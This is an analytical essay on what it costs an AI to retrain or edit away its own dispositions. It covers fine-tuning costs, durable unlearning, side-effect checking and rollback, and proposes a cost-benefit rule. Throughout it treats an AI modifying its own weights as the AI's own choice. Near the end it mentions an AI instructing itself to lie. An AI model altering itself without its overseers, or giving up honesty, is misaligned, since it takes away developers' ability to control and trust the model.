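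A disposition's wide reach may even mean that removing it takes less work for each mistake prevented, since correcting a common source of many faults can be easier than correcting them one by one. Nadaf's block during training eliminated misalignment in all 83 groups of test questions at once, and three million tokens of ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in situations that the advice never mentioned.

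This reply to the defender does not cover every form of entanglement. A bad disposition may share weights with a useful ability, as recklessness apparently does with the ability to write villains, or as curiosity did with double-checking in the two-weight network. This sharing makes the disposition harder to remove but no more harmful to keep, as interference does when researchers edit facts. That is a reason for caution, but an AI would have to show that the particular disposition shares weights with a useful ability. It could not infer this from how much of its behavior the disposition affects.

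Patchy dispositions, which appear only in some situations, present nearly the reverse problem. If the AI flatters people only when they show it their poetry, a small amount of training on conversations about poetry would probably cure it, with little risk to anything else. The effort of retraining is then a poor reason to keep the habit, but somebody has to find it first. If the habit appears in one out of a thousand kinds of situation and the AI tests itself in a hundred of them, chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of finding it. Reading the AI's written reasoning may not help much either, since Lindsey notes that the newest Claude models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

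Apparent success can also mislead the AI. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test cases can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. If an AI noticed its curiosity while sorting files and trained itself not to act on it during that task, its file-sorting tests would no longer detect the impulse. It might still spend hours every month following links on web pages, but it would no longer have an obvious reason to look for the cause.

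## What retraining and checking cost, and what makes them cheaper

A single correction to a large model's weights usually takes very little computation, even though training the model from scratch takes an enormous amount. Making the correction last takes more, and finding out what else it changed can take far more than making it.

### The computation for one change

A network uses about 2 operations per weight to process each token of text, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more, as *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains. The standard estimate is therefore

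operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The table applies it to a model with 70 billion weights.

| | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $21 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $14 |

The first training takes 1.5 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning. The dollar figures assume, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) does, that an older graphics processor costs $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. The top row is realistic, since *Apertus* (2025) gives a detailed count of 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the first training of an open model of the same size.

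Reinforcement learning takes more computation per example. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the computation for generating answers, running a reference copy of the model over them, and adjusting the weights. By the same rule of thumb, these steps take 2, 2 and 6 operations per weight per token. The model also generates several answers to each question. With eight answers, a question takes about 13 times as much computation as training on one ready-made answer of the same length.

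Commercial prices are higher than these estimates, but still low. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training a model with 8 billion weights on Tinker, a fine-tuning service, at $0.40 per million tokens, rising to $0.44 in July 2026. The estimate above puts the computation at about $0.16. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* (2026) lists $0.48 to $8 per million tokens at Together AI and $3 to $25 at OpenAI, so ten million tokens would cost between about $5 and $250. OpenAI charges $100 per hour for reinforcement learning on its o4-mini model, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. But OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so some customers may not be allowed to change a model even if they can easily afford it.

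If one round of fine-tuning removed a bad habit for good, the price of computation would be a very weak reason to keep it.

### Removal that lasts

Fine-tuning often hides a behaviour without removing what produces it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation, based on models that learned an artificial grammar and then trained further on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for much longer. Experiments with ordinary language gave similar results.

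He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how easily a behaviour returns after being trained away. They trained a model with 20 billion weights to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a note that a researcher at MIT had chosen option E. They then removed the cheating with several training methods and trained the resulting models further. The table shows how often a hint made a model switch from the right answer to the planted one.

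| How they removed the cheating | Straight afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, their own method, starts some answers with the opening words of an old, bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives little practice at this, because the model writes each answer from the beginning and, once it has mostly stopped cheating, rarely gets far into a bad one.

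This takes more computation, but not much more. In its most durable setting, PEARL generates 24 continuations for each question. For a thousand questions with 500-token answers, one pass on the 70-billion-weight model would cost about $30 by the estimate above. The training method also seems to matter more than the extra computation. In a second experiment, He and colleagues removed the broad misbehaviour that a model had picked up from insecure code, then trained it on 18,000 more examples of such code. The model then misbehaved 1.5% of the time if they had used ordinary reinforcement learning with 24 answers per question to remove the misbehaviour, and 0.12% of the time if they had used PEARL.

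In a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than the method did against 2,000 new examples of cheating. Unrelated training brought back the cheating but not the broad misbehaviour, so an AI could not assume that every disposition it removed would return at the same rate.

Much stronger guarantees are possible, but they take far more computation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. Its outputs became almost indistinguishable from that model's, but it relearned Korean far faster. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation, and here it transferred the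 visible behaviour without the hidden ability.

Starting from random weights means paying for most of the first training again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old network only partly:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights), and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% as many training steps. But each distillation step also runs the network being imitated, which would raise 6 operations to 8 and use up much or all of the saving.

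For the 70-billion-weight model, even 60% of the first training would cost about $13 million. That price might make sense for removing knowledge of how to build weapons, which somebody may deliberately try to restore. An AI's curiosity might return gradually through ordinary later training, but nobody is trying to restore it. The AI could repeat the $14 correction each time that happened, and the durable method would become cheaper only after almost a million repetitions. Each repetition changes the weights again, though, so somebody has to check it.

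### Checking what else has changed

A test of the intended change is easy to write. If the change is meant to stop the AI from opening useless files, the AI can count how many it opens. Testing behaviours that nobody meant to touch is harder. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that, after training for honesty, can no longer keep a surprise or stay in character. A test of honesty would count both losses as improvements. Standard tests of general ability may also miss side effects, since Anand's edited models passed one and still judged evidence badly.

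If a fault appears in one answer out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing a thousand behaviours this way takes three million answers. At 500 tokens per answer and 2 operations per weight per token, generating them would take 50 times as much computation as the fine-tuning in the table and cost about $700.

The computation is still cheap for a company, but somebody also has to choose the thousand behaviours, write the questions, grade the answers and investigate false alarms. If the AI compares its scores before and after the change, and treats a difference as real when chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time, about 50 of the thousand behaviours will seem to have changed even if none has.

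In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), choosing which weights to switch off in a model with 8 billion weights took less than two minutes, and testing one version on one benchmark took about ten. The main experiments took about 120 hours of processor time, including grading, but they compared many versions, so checking one edit would take less. More worryingly, the first grading program, which looked for keywords, overrated the edit by about 30 percentage points, and the researchers discovered this only when they added a better grader. An AI checking changes to itself would therefore also need to check that its tests are accurate.

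### Costs outside the model

When many people use a model, changing it also affects them and the company that runs it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (May 2026) describes these drawbacks. The paper is about the model spec, a document in which a company sets out how its models should behave.

Many people have to agree on a spec, including lawyers, engineers, managers and customers, and any large change means consulting them again. The company may also have built its training around the spec's form, so switching from a list of rules to a description of a character, for instance, might require a different way of making training data. People who wrote the old spec may be attached to it. Users have had billions of conversations with the current model, so the company probably knows where its behaviour goes wrong, while a new behaviour may have faults that nobody has found yet.

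Pride causes delay but hardly justifies it. The loss of assurance matters much more, because no set of tests is as varied as billions of conversations. But a long record supports keeping a disposition only if the record is good. If it shows an AI wasting ten hours a month on useless files, long use has made the case against the disposition more certain.

Outside software can depend on old behaviour too. Forethought gives the example of developers who assume that the model will refuse plainly harmful requests, and who would have to add their own filters if it stopped. Users also get used to a model's manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. Their attachment can also protect bad habits. People who enjoy an assistant's flattery may complain when it stops, which makes the flattery harder to remove.

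A company can reduce these costs by preparing early. It can draft an alternative spec, gather opinions on it, build the training data and tests, and try the new behaviour on a small internal model. This preparation takes work even if the change never happens, so it makes sense only for changes that are fairly likely or might become urgent. Most of it would be unnecessary for the curiosity impulse, which few outsiders rely on.

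### Saved copies and trial runs

The simplest protection against a bad change is to keep a copy of the old weights. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, about as much as a large video game. Restoring the copy, called rollback, avoids the need to repair damage by further training, but it helps only if somebody notices the damage.

Suppose a change has an 80% chance of saving an AI 100 hours and a 20% chance of doing damage that will eventually lose it 1,000. Without a saved copy of its old weights, the AI would lose 120 hours on average. Suppose instead that it can restore the old weights with 10 hours' work as soon as it notices the damage. It would then gain an average of 58 hours if it had a 90% chance of noticing, but lose 61 if it had only a 30% chance. In this example, rollback makes the change worthwhile only if the AI would catch the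 damage at least 61% of the time, so spending less on testing can easily turn the expected gain into a loss, even with a saved copy.

Damage is also harder to undo when it is found late. An AI that finds it after fifty further edits must roll back and either give up all fifty or work out which to make again. Rollback also restores only the weights, so if the AI has sent bad advice to a thousand people in the meantime, they will still have that advice.

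Trying the change on a copy avoids this last problem, because the old version can keep working while the new one is tested. The old version can also help judge the results, which is useful if the edit might have harmed the AI's judgement. An AI that has become worse at weighing evidence may also be worse at noticing the change. Running both versions takes extra computation, and designing good tests takes as much work as before.

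Saved copies also help in deciding when to stop training. A common procedure is to save several during training, test them all and keep the best. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that this takes storage and repeated testing, and propose an automatic stopping rule for making a model forget a text. At each point in the text, the rule compares the model's score for the original next word with its scores for the most likely alternatives. Training stops when the gap is small in enough places. This saves computation, but the rule uses only the text to be forgotten, so it cannot show whether the model has lost anything else.

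### Add-on modules and separate memory

Developers can freeze the original weights and train a small module that adds a correction. The usual method, LoRA, multiplies two thin tables together to produce a correction for the whole of a large table of weights. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million entries. Two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, have about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

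The module is small enough to store hundreds of versions, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. Although the module is only 0.4% of the model's size, training it saves only about a third of the computation, because the text still has to pass through the entire network and the signals that show how to adjust the module have to pass back through it. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), this skips only about half of the backward calculation, which reduces the total from about 6 operations per weight per token to about 4. Several modules can also train on the same hardware at once, and The Decoder reports that Tinker's makers expect this to reduce costs.

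The module's correction still causes interference, affecting unrelated inputs much as an ordinary edit does. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to teach a model 2,000 new facts, including AdaLoRA, a method of this kind. AdaLoRA succeeded on 61% of them, but the model's score on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 86.8% to 51.1%.

Their own method, EngramEdit, did much better by using a different kind of network. Some recent models have a memory separate from their main weights, in the form of a large table. As the model reads, it looks up the last few words in the table and adds the entry it finds to its calculations. EngramEdit changes only entries in this table. It has the model phrase each new fact in several ways, finds the entries those phrasings use, and calculates one set of changes that works for all the phrasings. It makes smaller changes to entries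 for short or common phrases, because unrelated sentences use those too.

After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time, and 97.0% when the researchers reworded the question. Its score on facts that should have stayed the same was 85.2%, slightly below the original. After 5,000 edits, it kept over 96% of its average score on general tests. It also used the new facts in multi-step reasoning with nearly three times the accuracy of the next best method. Separate memory therefore eases the problem of edits that change one answer but not the answers that depend on it.

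Some interference remains, because unrelated sentences can share a phrase with an edited fact. Cai and colleagues traced over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions to cases where the model had looked up an edited entry. A more serious limitation is that the method works on facts, while a disposition like curiosity, which affects what the AI does with any file regardless of its name, probably lies mostly in the main weights. Switching off such a memory badly damages a model's factual knowledge but largely spares its ability to understand and reason about a text in front of it. Separate memory may therefore make it easy for an AI to correct what it knows about files without making it any easier to change how it treats them.

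### Edits confined to part of the network

Other methods do change the main weights, but are designed to avoid changing the parts that matter most to everything else. In *HiEdit*, one small auxiliary network chooses which layers to change for each fact, and another calculates the changes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had it change half of the available layers each time. After 8,000 edits, the model scored 48% on one set of unrelated questions, compared with 30% to 34% when the layers were picked at random.

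Zhang and colleagues' filter, REVIVE, keeps edits away from a network's dominant directions and works on top of other editing methods. Without it, MEMIT reduced a model's general abilities to almost nothing within 3,000 edits. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general abilities after 10,000 edits.

A third method rotates a layer's table of weights instead of adding to it. Rotating a vector, as when (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), doesn't change its length, so the weights cannot grow out of control as they do under repeated additions. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models kept 95.73% of their general abilities. The rotation has to be chosen carefully, because a random one would also preserve every length but would presumably ruin the model.

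These methods reduce interference and allow long series of edits that would otherwise destroy a model. They protect facts close to the edited ones less well. On a second set of unrelated questions, the score of HiEdit's model fell from 90% to 46% after 8,000 edits, although a similar model kept most of its general scores through 10,000. With REVIVE and MEMIT together, the score on such questions fell from 90% to 62%.

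All three methods were also built to edit facts, and protecting the dominant directions could make it harder to change a disposition. If curiosity depends partly on those directions, a filter that keeps every edit out of them may leave the curiosity in place.

### Instructions instead of edits

An AI may not need to change its weights. It could instead begin every task with an instruction such as "open an unfamiliar file only if it is likely to save more time than it takes to read". This needs no retraining, cannot damage the weights, and is easy to undo by deleting the instruction.

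The model has to process an instruction in the prompt every time it is used. *MELABenchv1* (2025), which compares prompted models with fine-tuned ones on tasks in Maltese, notes that training takes vastly more computation than answering one question, but that every example added to a prompt increases the computation for each answer. Processing an instruction of 100 tokens takes roughly 200 operations per weight each time, and fine-tuning on ten million tokens takes roughly 60 million. The instruction therefore takes less total computation for about the first 300,000 uses. Storing the processed instruction and reusing it would raise that number.

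An instruction still needs checking, because one that discourages opening files might also make the AI skip a file it badly needs. It also leaves the impulse in place, so the old behaviour may return when the instruction is missing or loses influence during a long task. But an AI that objects only to the wasted hours loses nothing by keeping the impulse, as long as the instruction works. The instruction also gives the AI an easy way to test the change before altering any weights. If a month without following its curiosity turns out badly, the AI has learned something about what the impulse was good for.

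### Waiting for a successor

Companies regularly replace their models, and a change that would be expensive to make in a finished model may add very little to the cost of training the next one. The company has to pay for that training and test the new model thoroughly anyway, so one more change does not require a separate round of checks. It does, however, make it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

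Removal can be more durable at this stage too. Lee and colleagues note that if a company already plans to distil a model into a smaller or cheaper one, suppressing an unwanted ability beforehand adds little to the cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model against medical knowledge, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, throughout its first training. To match a model that had seen the medical texts, it later needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had merely trained without them. Both results concern knowledge and abilities, and might not hold for dispositions.

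Waiting for a successor leaves the fault in the old model in the meantime. Suppose the successor is due in six months, and leaving the curiosity impulse out of it takes an extra twenty hours of work. If the impulse wastes sixty hours in the old model before then, the total is eighty hours, far less than the two hundred it would take to remove the impulse now. The answer would be different for a habit of giving dangerous medical advice, which nobody should leave alone for six months to save some work.

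The successor may also inherit the impulse, because companies train new models partly on answers and reasoning written by old ones. Forethought cites experiments in which a model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers removed every example of the teacher acting on them. So deleting the records in which the AI opened useless files might not be enough, because the reasoning in the remaining records could still pass on the impulse. Forethought expects that contrary training data can fairly easily override a well-defined behaviour, but that broad attitudes will be harder to change. A rule about which files to open therefore seems easier to change than a general taste for the unfamiliar.

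## Adding up the costs for a person and for a self-modifying model

Whether an AI should remove its curiosity depends on all these costs together, and on how much it stands to gain. A single rule can combine them. Revise a disposition when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H* > *S* + *W* + *V* + *kqL*(1 − *d*)

No source states the rule in this form. It adds up costs that philosophers and engineers describe separately.

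The left side is the expected benefit of removing the disposition, where *p* is the chance that it is a defect, *G* is the gain from removing it if it is, and *H* is the loss if it was useful. On the right side, *S*, *W* and *V* are the costs of finding the disposition, retraining and checking. The last term is the expected damage to other behaviours, where *k* is the number of behaviours entangled with the disposition, *q* is the chance of harm to each, *L* is the loss from each harm, and *d* is the chance that the agent catches a harm and undoes it.

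The rule leaves out the earlier effort of recording reasons, but good records make *S* smaller and give the agent a better estimate of *p*. *S* matters only before the search, so an AI that has already noticed its curiosity has spent *S* and should ignore it when deciding what to do next.

Suppose that the AI's curiosity wastes ten hours a month, or 360 hours over three years, and that the AI is 80% sure the impulse is a defect. If the AI is wrong, removing the impulse will make it miss useful discoveries worth 240 hours. The expected benefit of removal is then 0.8 × 360 − 0.2 × 240 = 240 hours.

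### Three agents

The table applies the rule to a person with the same habit, a model that edits its only copy of its weights, and a model that tries its edits on copies first. The numbers are invented and given in hours of work. They roughly match the evidence that practice takes people a long time, while fine-tuning a model takes very little time but has more side effects.

| | Person | Model editing its only copy | Model testing on copies |
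|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the disposition (*S*) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Retraining (*W*) | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking (*V*) | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Entangled behaviours (*k*) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of harm to each (*q*) | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss per harm (*L*) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of catching and undoing it (*d*) | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Expected damage | 25 | 400 | 50 |
| Total cost | 100 | 431 | 171 |
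| Expected benefit minus cost | +140 | −191 | +69 |

The person and the careful model should revise, but the model with only one copy should not. That model might detect 60% of the damage but repair only a third of what it detects, so it would repair 20% of the total, as shown in the table.

The person recovers the time spent on the revision after 15 months, and the careful model after about 26. If a company plans to replace the model in two years, even the careful model should leave its curiosity unchanged.

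Fan and colleagues provide some evidence about both kinds of model. Their model with 27 billion weights compared its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In its first eight sessions under a stricter procedure, which added a test on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit five times. The model with 9 billion weights also tested its edits, but this did not protect it when it submitted an edit that the tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Without a saved copy, it could not have returned to its earlier weights.

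Failed attempts also take time. If only three attempts in eight succeed, each success takes an average of 8/3 rounds of retraining and checking. That would raise the careful model's total from 171 hours to about 339, more than the change is worth. The comparison is loose, because Fan and colleagues' model was searching for any edit that would help, while the AI in the example has already identified what to remove. Even so, failed attempts could easily reverse the result for the careful model.

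A better search can reduce the damage. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues used noise to overwrite part of one table of weights in a copy of the large model, leaving the copy unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty table and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. But it had also changed 19 healthy tables, and without those changes accuracy would have returned to 55.0%. A model with only one copy would be worse off, since it would have to plan the repair with damaged weights.

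### When entanglement decides the matter

The next table shows the careful model's net gain for different values of *k* and *d*, with everything else unchanged.

| Entangled behaviours | Undoes 50% of harms | Undoes 90% | Undoes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +94 | +114 | +118.5 |
| 1,000 | −131 | +69 | +114 |
| 10,000 | −2,381 | −381 | +69 |

With 100 entangled behaviours, the change is worthwhile even if the AI catches none of the harm. With 10,000, it is worthwhile only if the AI catches and undoes about 98% of the harm. Ten times as many entangled behaviours do no more damage overall if the share of harm the AI misses is a tenth as large.

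The table makes the bottom row look too favourable, because checking 10,000 behaviours would take more than 100 hours. Suppose each check takes six minutes (0.1 hours). An unchecked behaviour adds 0.5 hours of expected damage, while a checked one adds 0.15 hours, 0.1 for the check and 0.05 for the harm it misses. Checking is therefore well worth the effort, but each entangled behaviour still adds to the total, and above about 1,460 of them the AI should not modify its curiosity.

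The number of instances matters even more. A person who breaks a habit improves only one person, but a company may run a thousand instances of a model on the same weights. A change then has a thousand times the benefit and does a thousand times the damage, but the company has to find the fault, retrain and check only once. For the careful model, the benefit would be 240,000 hours and the damage 50,000 hours, while finding the fault, retraining and checking would still take 121 hours.

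Running more instances doesn't make careless editing worthwhile. With the first table's 20% chance of undoing harm, the damage would be 400,000 hours, still far more than the benefit. So for a widely used model, the costs of retraining and checking are negligible, and entanglement is the only cost that could justify leaving a substantial defect alone. Much more checking would also be worthwhile for the company, since spending 10,000 hours to raise *d* from 90% to 99% would prevent 45,000 hours of damage.

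The rule assumes that the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. In Anand's results, however, changes to five layers did little harm separately but a great deal together. A long series of edits can also ruin a model suddenly. For a model with no backup, a 1% chance of a collapse that loses 20,000 hours would add 200 hours to the expected loss. A saved copy would remove most of that, because a collapse is easy to notice.

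### What it costs a person to change

The person in the first table has a low chance of harm and a lot of retraining to do. The theory of how brains learn in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives some support to both. It describes two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences in largely separate patterns, while the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge in connections that many memories share.

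If you meet a lion at a watering hole, you need to remember it the first time. But storing that memory all at once in the neocortex's shared connections could disrupt what you know about other animals. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores the encounter and later replays it, mixed with other memories, so that the neocortex can adjust a little at a time, which limits the interference. Recordings from rodents show replay at about twenty times the original speed, often during sleep, and rats form lasting memories less well when researchers disrupt replay.

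Slow learning is necessary only when new information conflicts with old. Rats that had spent weeks learning which flavour went with which place in an arena could learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each. In a simulation, a network that knew about birds easily learned about another bird that flies, but needed slow, mixed practice to learn about one that swims instead. Giving up an impulse conflicts with established behaviour, so it probably takes slow practice too.

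New learning can interfere with old learning in people too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) asked people to learn where plants grow on an imaginary planet in summer and in winter. One rule linked the two places, for example that the winter place is always 120° clockwise from the summer one. People then learned about new plants, whose rule was similar for one group, differing by 30°, and differed by 180° for the other. When the first plants returned, 38 of the 80 people in the 30° group mistakenly applied the new rule to them. Very few people in the 180° group did. Small neural networks showed the same pattern more strongly. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in brains and networks when tasks are similar but not identical.

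The tasks followed each other closely, leaving little time for replay during sleep, so the experiment may exaggerate interference in ordinary life. Still, the 0.1% in the table may be too low. At 1%, the same as for the models, the person's expected damage would be 250 hours and the total 325, so the person should keep the habit.

Replacing a model's curiosity with a calculation that leads it to open mostly the same files is like a person learning a new rule that differs from the old one by 30°. These results suggest that the new rule is likely to spill over into related behaviour. But a person who uses the wrong rule is only 30° out, compared with 180° in the other group. Similarity therefore seems to make harm more likely but each harm smaller, so an estimate of the cost of revision has to include both the chance of harm and its size.

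Beliefs are entangled as well. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025) argue in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality* that changing one belief forces a person to adjust others, so resisting change can be a rational way to balance coherence, accuracy and computational cost. People tend to adjust peripheral beliefs first.

*Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 119 people read a psychologist's sketch of Tom, an orderly student with little feeling for others. They were warned that the tests behind the sketch might not be valid, and then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children. Only 8% concluded that the sketch was unreliable, while 75% added an explanation for the conflict, such as Tom having had a hard time growing up. Across three stories, 37%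 of answers doubted the original report and 52% added an explanation.

By Harman's count, adding one belief about Tom's childhood is a smaller change than giving up everything in the sketch. But the experiment did not measure effort, and effort does not easily explain why the stories differed. The share of people who doubted the report rose to 42% for a story about social relations and 60% for one about physical events, although doubting it was presumably no easier in those stories. People may find it more plausible that a person has a hidden side than that a physical object does.

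### A price on distance

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, express the cost of changing a belief in a formula. A person who starts with belief *p* and observes *o* adopts the new belief *q* that maximises

*F* = *U*(*q*, *o*) − λ *D*(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here *p* and *q* are sets of probabilities, unlike in the decision rule. *U* is the usefulness of the new belief, which can include comfort, social acceptance and how well it explains the observation. *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time weighted by the new probabilities, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the old belief. If λ is zero, people adopt whichever belief is most useful to them, and as λ grows without limit, they stop changing their beliefs.

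Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a shop is open, and then you see evidence that is four times as likely when the shop is open as when it is shut. If you care only about explaining that evidence and λ is 1, the formula gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, 63%. If λ is 2, your belief rises only to 46%, and if λ is 10, to 33%.

The standard answer already penalizes distance from earlier beliefs, so the divergence term can't simply represent mental effort. Even a reasoner with unlimited time would give weight to its earlier beliefs. Only the extra reluctance to revise when λ is above 1 might come from saving effort.

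In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents with opposite wishes saw the same evidence. Their beliefs ended up far apart when λ was low and close together when it was high, because a large penalty on changing beliefs limits wishful thinking as well as learning. This fits Harman's view that saved effort is content-neutral, but Hyland and Albarracin say the model still needs testing on people.

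Research on the social costs of changing one's mind found that American partisans expected considerably more backlash from their own side for dissenting than they actually got. People may therefore keep some beliefs because they overestimate those costs.

Developers use a similar formula when they train models by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty for divergence from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues note that developers do this partly to keep training stable, but that it also reduces forgetting. So there is evidence that greater divergence is associated with real damage in networks, while Hyland and Albarracin mostly assume such a link for people.

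### Small steps or large revisions

A penalty on divergence favours small steps. Moving a belief from 50% to 90% in one step gives a divergence of about 0.37. Moving it to 70% first gives 0.08 and then 0.12, for a total of 0.20. Hyland and Albarracin therefore recommend leading people to new beliefs gradually. They also argue from thermodynamics that taking more steps lowers the minimum energy wasted, but they admit that nobody knows how much this matters in a brain.

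For a model, each step may need its own round of checking, and that can reverse the advice. Suppose an AI has many small bad habits. Removing one would bring a benefit of 30 hours, but finding it takes 5 hours and the expected damage is 10. That leaves 15 hours, while a round of retraining and checking takes 101, so an AI that judged each habit separately would never fix any of them. Fixing seven in the same round would be worthwhile, because together they leave 105 hours.

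Larger batches can be worse because changes made together can interfere with one another. Zweiger and colleagues suspect this happened when their model learned 200 passages at once. With study notes written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 46.3% for single passages to 39.4% for the large batch, a bigger drop than with the model's own notes. If every habit in the batch adds half an hour of damage for each of the others, the revision is worthwhile only for batches of 10 to 21 habits, and 15 or 16 is best.

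An AI can also share the work of learning how to change itself. Zweiger and colleagues' model practised on about 500 trial edits, which would take four to six hours if run one after another at 30 to 45 seconds each. This practice raised its accuracy on single new passages from 39.7% to 47.0%, and it could keep using the skill.

On this accounting, rare, large revisions are therefore better than none. Between revisions, an AI that followed this policy would behave much like one that follows Harman's rule. But at each revision it would also examine dispositions that nobody had challenged, which Harman's rule never requires. It should fix urgent faults without waiting to batch them with others.

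### The reversal test

An agent that likes things as they are can always raise its estimate of what a change would cost. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this kind of bias. It describes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their less reliable service, and under 6% wanted to switch to the reliable one.

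The test applies when someone thinks it would be bad to increase something. If they think it would also be bad to decrease it, they should explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. For example, an AI that wants neither more nor less curiosity has to explain why its current amount is better than slightly more or slightly less.

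The AI might reply that training found the best amount of curiosity. Bostrom and Ord discuss the same reply about evolution, and point out that a sweet tooth helped people when food was scarce but harms them when chocolate is always within reach. Likewise, training may have given the AI the right amount of curiosity for its training tasks, but its present work may call for less.

The cost of the transition is a better answer because it doesn't require the present level to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept that this cost may justify the United States in not adopting the metric system, and that making everyone four inches taller would require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. If the careful model would need 171 hours to change its curiosity in either direction, it can reasonably refuse both changes unless one is worth more than that time. But Bostrom and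 Ord warn that people easily overstate such costs, which arise only once, while the benefits may be permanent.

Attachment to the present state is not evidence that it is better overall. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have grown fond of what they had, and Bostrom and Ord do not call that irrational. Feelings matter only as consequences of a change, for instance if users would be upset to lose a familiar assistant.

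Bostrom and Ord have a second test, which they think accounts for transition costs. Suppose a faulty update is about to double the AI's curiosity, and the AI edits itself to cancel the effect. Later the company withdraws the update, and the edit leaves the AI with less curiosity than it started with. If the AI would not restore the missing curiosity, Bostrom and Ord would take this as a strong reason to think that reducing it would have been good in the first place.

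The test works well for its original example, a safe and affordable treatment that raises intelligence. It works less well when every change takes a lot of resources. If restoring the curiosity takes 171 hours and having it back is worth only 100 hours, the AI should leave it out, even though it would be better off with it. To find out whether the AI is better off with less curiosity, we would have to ask what it would choose if changing in either direction took no resources.

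## Whether cost justifies keeping a disposition or only delays its removal

An AI may keep a disposition because it judges the disposition to be good, or only because removing it would take too much work. People often keep an old boiler for a reason like the second. The price of a new one justifies running the old one for another winter, but it doesn't make the old one good, and the owner would accept a free replacement at once.

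### Endorsing, tolerating and overriding

An agent endorses a disposition if it would keep the disposition even if removal took no effort. It tolerates a disposition if it would accept effortless removal but won't make the effort removal actually takes. It overrides a disposition if it leaves the disposition in place but acts against it. Suppose a man is afraid of dogs. If he thinks the fear keeps him safe and would keep it even if he could easily lose it, he endorses it. If he finds the fear silly but crosses the road to avoid dogs because he has no time for therapy, he tolerates it. If he walks past the dogs with his heart pounding, he overrides it.

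An impulse has to be overridden each time it arises, as when a man who fears dogs must be brave every time he meets one. But overriding an impulse can take little effort even when removing it would take a lot. An AI can override its curiosity with a short instruction, for example. The difficulty of removing an impulse is therefore a reason to keep it, but not a reason to act on it.

The same is true of good dispositions. An AI that is honest only because of its training, and sees no point in honesty, might find its honesty too difficult to remove and instead instruct itself to lie when lying helps.

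### The right kind of reason for an impulse

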